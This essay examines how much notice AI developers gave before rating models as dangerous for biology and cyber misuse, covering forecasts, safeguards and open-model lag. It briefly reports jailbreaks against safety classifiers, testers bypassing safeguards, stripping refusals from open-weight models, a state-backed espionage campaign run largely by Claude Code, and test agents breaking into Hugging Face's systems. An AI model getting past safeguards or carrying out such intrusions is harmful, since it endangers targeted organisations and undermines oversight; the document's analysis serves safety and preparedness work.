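The date of 24 February comes from *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Wu, 2025), a blog post about that model's release. Critical is the only level above High, so readers could tell from OpenAI's first High cyber rating which level to watch for next, although the rating was not a forecast.

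OpenAI gave 308, 142 or 29 days' notice of ChatGPT agent, depending on which warning is counted. In September 2024 it wrote that o1-preview's help to experts "may provide a leading indicator of future developments", but added in the next sentence that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. Few people would have started preparing on that basis. OpenAI was much clearer in the deep research card of February 2025, where it specified who would soon get help and which threshold that would cross, and said it expected its models to get there "in the near future". That card came 142 days ahead, which is probably the fairest figure.

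OpenAI never gave a date. In its April 2025 framework, published 93 days before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Its 18 June notice, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), refers only to "upcoming" models. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the company would not give an exact timeframe but expected some successors of o3 to reach High.

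Anthropic's February notice was easier to check. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) repeated the warning in March, 64 days before the company released two models on 22 May. Anthropic applied the safeguards only to the larger one, Opus 4.

None of the 2025 notices left enough time to run and report a trial that could have settled the doubt. The laboratory trial that summer took eight weeks, and its report came out 180 days after it ended, a total of 236 days, not counting planning and recruitment. Of the biology notices, only those from 2023 and 2024 came that far ahead.

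### The forecast of 2023

Anthropic's earliest warning is the only one with a range of dates. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, the company's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that people cannot learn certain steps towards a biological weapon from Google or textbooks (Amodei, 2023). Models could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards.

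The evidence came from more than 150 hours that biosecurity experts had spent probing Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, reported that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, and that larger models did so more often. Anthropic thought the added help was probably small at the time but growing fairly fast.

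For the pace of progress, Amodei suggested multiplying three things: the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold each year, that speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. The slowest and fastest combinations give yearly growth of

2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

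Over two years, the product would grow between 32-fold and 400-fold. This growth is a good reason to expect much more capable models by 2025, but we can't use it to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so the range of two to three years must have depended heavily on judgement.

That range ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections 64 days before it began. Amodei had predicted that models would have an ability, but in May 2025 Anthropic had only been unable to rule it out, and it still had not settled the question when the range ended. The forecast therefore looks very accurate only if the ASL-3 decision counts as the predicted event. The absence of a known attack doesn't count against the forecast, because Amodei had made it conditional on a lack of safeguards and the leading developers had added some.

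### Who had the time and what they did with it

Developers had the most time because they see test results long before the public does. Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting with an early one, and OpenAI also tests its models during training.

Anthropic used its 87 days to test new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not yet need these safeguards. It offered rewards to people who could get past the classifiers, working with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. The participants and other testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic says it found effective fixes for the weaknesses these jailbreaks revealed.

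Anthropic also prepared more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One of them, which it describes as more specific to AI, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying them would take more than nine days, which leaves far more time to notice the theft.

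Much of this work had started before the public notice, so Anthropic had been preparing for longer than 87 days. In February it reported that it had already made significant progress towards ASL-3, and in 2023 it had said that classifier-based filters were running on its public model.

OpenAI had also started preparing before it gave its own notice. By 18 June it had put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3, which it rated below High, and had used the experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. It had also begun pairing biologists with people skilled at breaking safeguards, because few people could do both jobs.

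Some independent evidence suggests that work of this kind made a difference. AISI tested the biology safeguards of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. AISI found much less improvement in safeguards outside biology.

Governments had less time than developers but more than the public. In 2023 Anthropic privately briefed US officials, and Amodei said they found the results disquieting. He asked Congress to consider making safety tests mandatory and suggested that NIST oversee them. The United States set up a testing institute inside NIST, but developers still take part voluntarily. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic used their analysis in deciding on the model's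 safety level.

Early access can give outside testers little time. According to OpenAI, the non-profit METR received an early version of o1-preview 17 days before release and a later version 9 days before. METR said that in that time it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Health agencies, DNA manufacturers and other defenders had to rely mostly on the public notices. In February 2025 OpenAI encouraged better physical security for dangerous materials. In June it also recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new pathogens earlier. These suggestions were sensible, but hardly anyone could carry them out in the 29 days between the June notice and the release of ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI also invited government researchers and non-governmental organisations to a biodefence summit in July. It held back details that might help attackers get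 around its safeguards, which is reasonable but leaves defenders with less information to plan with.

Some readers learned of the risk only after the release. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) appeared five days after ChatGPT agent came out, and it gave designing a virus as an example of the danger. But OpenAI's head of safety systems had told Axios in June that the company was more worried about people copying threats that experts already knew well. A defender who relied on the Semafor article could have prepared for the wrong problem.

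### What outside forecasters expected

Outside experts mostly expected models to improve more slowly than they did. Over the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It published the results in July 2025. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

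Most of the specialists did not expect a model to do that before 2030. Follow-up work with SecureBio, the test's creator, suggested that o3 had already done it in April 2025, within months of the survey. By their own reasoning, the specialists should have rated the present risk about five times as high as they did. They also thought that safeguards on models, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

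Forecasts about practical work, by contrast, were too high. The panel consulted for the 2025 laboratory trial expected 27% of beginners with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The two groups of forecasters answered different questions, so their errors aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that experts underestimated how well models would do on written tests and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

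Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasts for its March 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities in its Gemini 1.0 models. The paper covered cybersecurity but not biology. The forecasters expected strong results between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. AISI recorded the first expert-level cyber task in 2025 and the first complete attack on its simulated company network in April 2026, which fits the early part of that range. But the forecasts were about Google DeepMind's own tests, so AISI's results can't properly confirm them. A range of several years is also too wide to help defenders much in deciding when to start preparing.

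### An attack that came before the ratings

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it identified as a group backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. It had detected the campaign in mid-September. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions in each operation. The model's output also contained errors, such as supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account.

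Anthropic published this report 84 days before OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's earlier ratings may have been correct. The attackers used another company's model, and people still directed the operations, so the campaign may not have met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold that could have triggered a warning. An organisation that waited for a High rating before improving its defences would have acted too late.

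A more useful warning had appeared about six months before Anthropic detected the campaign. In its March 2025 post, Anthropic described tests with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude could not attack these networks successfully by itself, but when researchers gave it specialised software tools, it used simple instructions to carry out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Other companies' models could do the same.

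The same post also reported a rise in ordinary test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic still concluded that its models did not substantially raise the risk to national security. The test with added tools was a better guide to what attackers would soon try, because attackers could also build software around a model.

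Similarly, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About seven weeks later, OpenAI designated its first Critical model.

### What the lead times leave out

The developer that issues a warning also decides when the later event happens. If Anthropic had held Opus 4 back for another 30 days, its lead time would have risen from 87 to 117 days with no change in what any model could do. After the February warning, the company decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protections even if it had not found them necessary, so the later event was partly its own choice. OpenAI probably already had results from a version of ChatGPT agent when it published its June notice. Short gaps like these reflect release schedules more than how suddenly an ability appeared.

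Every biology event in the table is a precautionary designation. Its date does not show when a model gained the ability, so nobody can calculate a lead time for the ability itself.

The table also leaves out warnings that proved wrong and events that nobody warned of. Suppose a company issues ten warnings in two years. Four of them precede a designation and six do not, while another four designations come without warning. A table listing only the warnings that a designation followed would show four successes and no failures, even though 40% of the warnings were right and half of the designations came without warning.

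In June 2025, Google DeepMind thought a later version of Gemini might reach the company's first critical cyber level within months, but in November it judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below that level. The warning may have been false or just early. A fair count of false alarms would need a full list of warnings, each naming an ability and a deadline, and most of the companies' notices had no deadline.

### The extra months before open models catch up

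Safeguards work only on models the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it, and the developer cannot fix downloaded copies. Anthropic raised this problem in 2023, when it suspected that attackers could adapt openly available models once these became capable enough.

In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from a general index of mathematics, programming and reasoning tests, and the eight-month figure from METR's tests of longer tasks. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound for that second measure. The gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, but after that the trend depended on which test was used.

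This gap gives defenders more time after a warning. If an open model matched Opus 4 four to eight months after its release, it would have appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Defenders would then have had about seven to eleven months from Anthropic's February 2025 notice until a model of that ability was available without safeguards, instead of 87 days. That is still a short time for a hospital network to replace old software, but long enough for a DNA manufacturer to tighten its checks on orders.

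The same calculation for cybersecurity gives June to October 2026 for an open model as capable as GPT-5.3-Codex, and January to May 2027 for one that matches GPT-6 Astra. These dates are rough because AISI's estimate is from 2025 and based on general tests. An open model could match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at long attacks, since the gap was wider on METR's longer tasks. It could also catch up sooner in a specific skill if its developer trained it for that skill.
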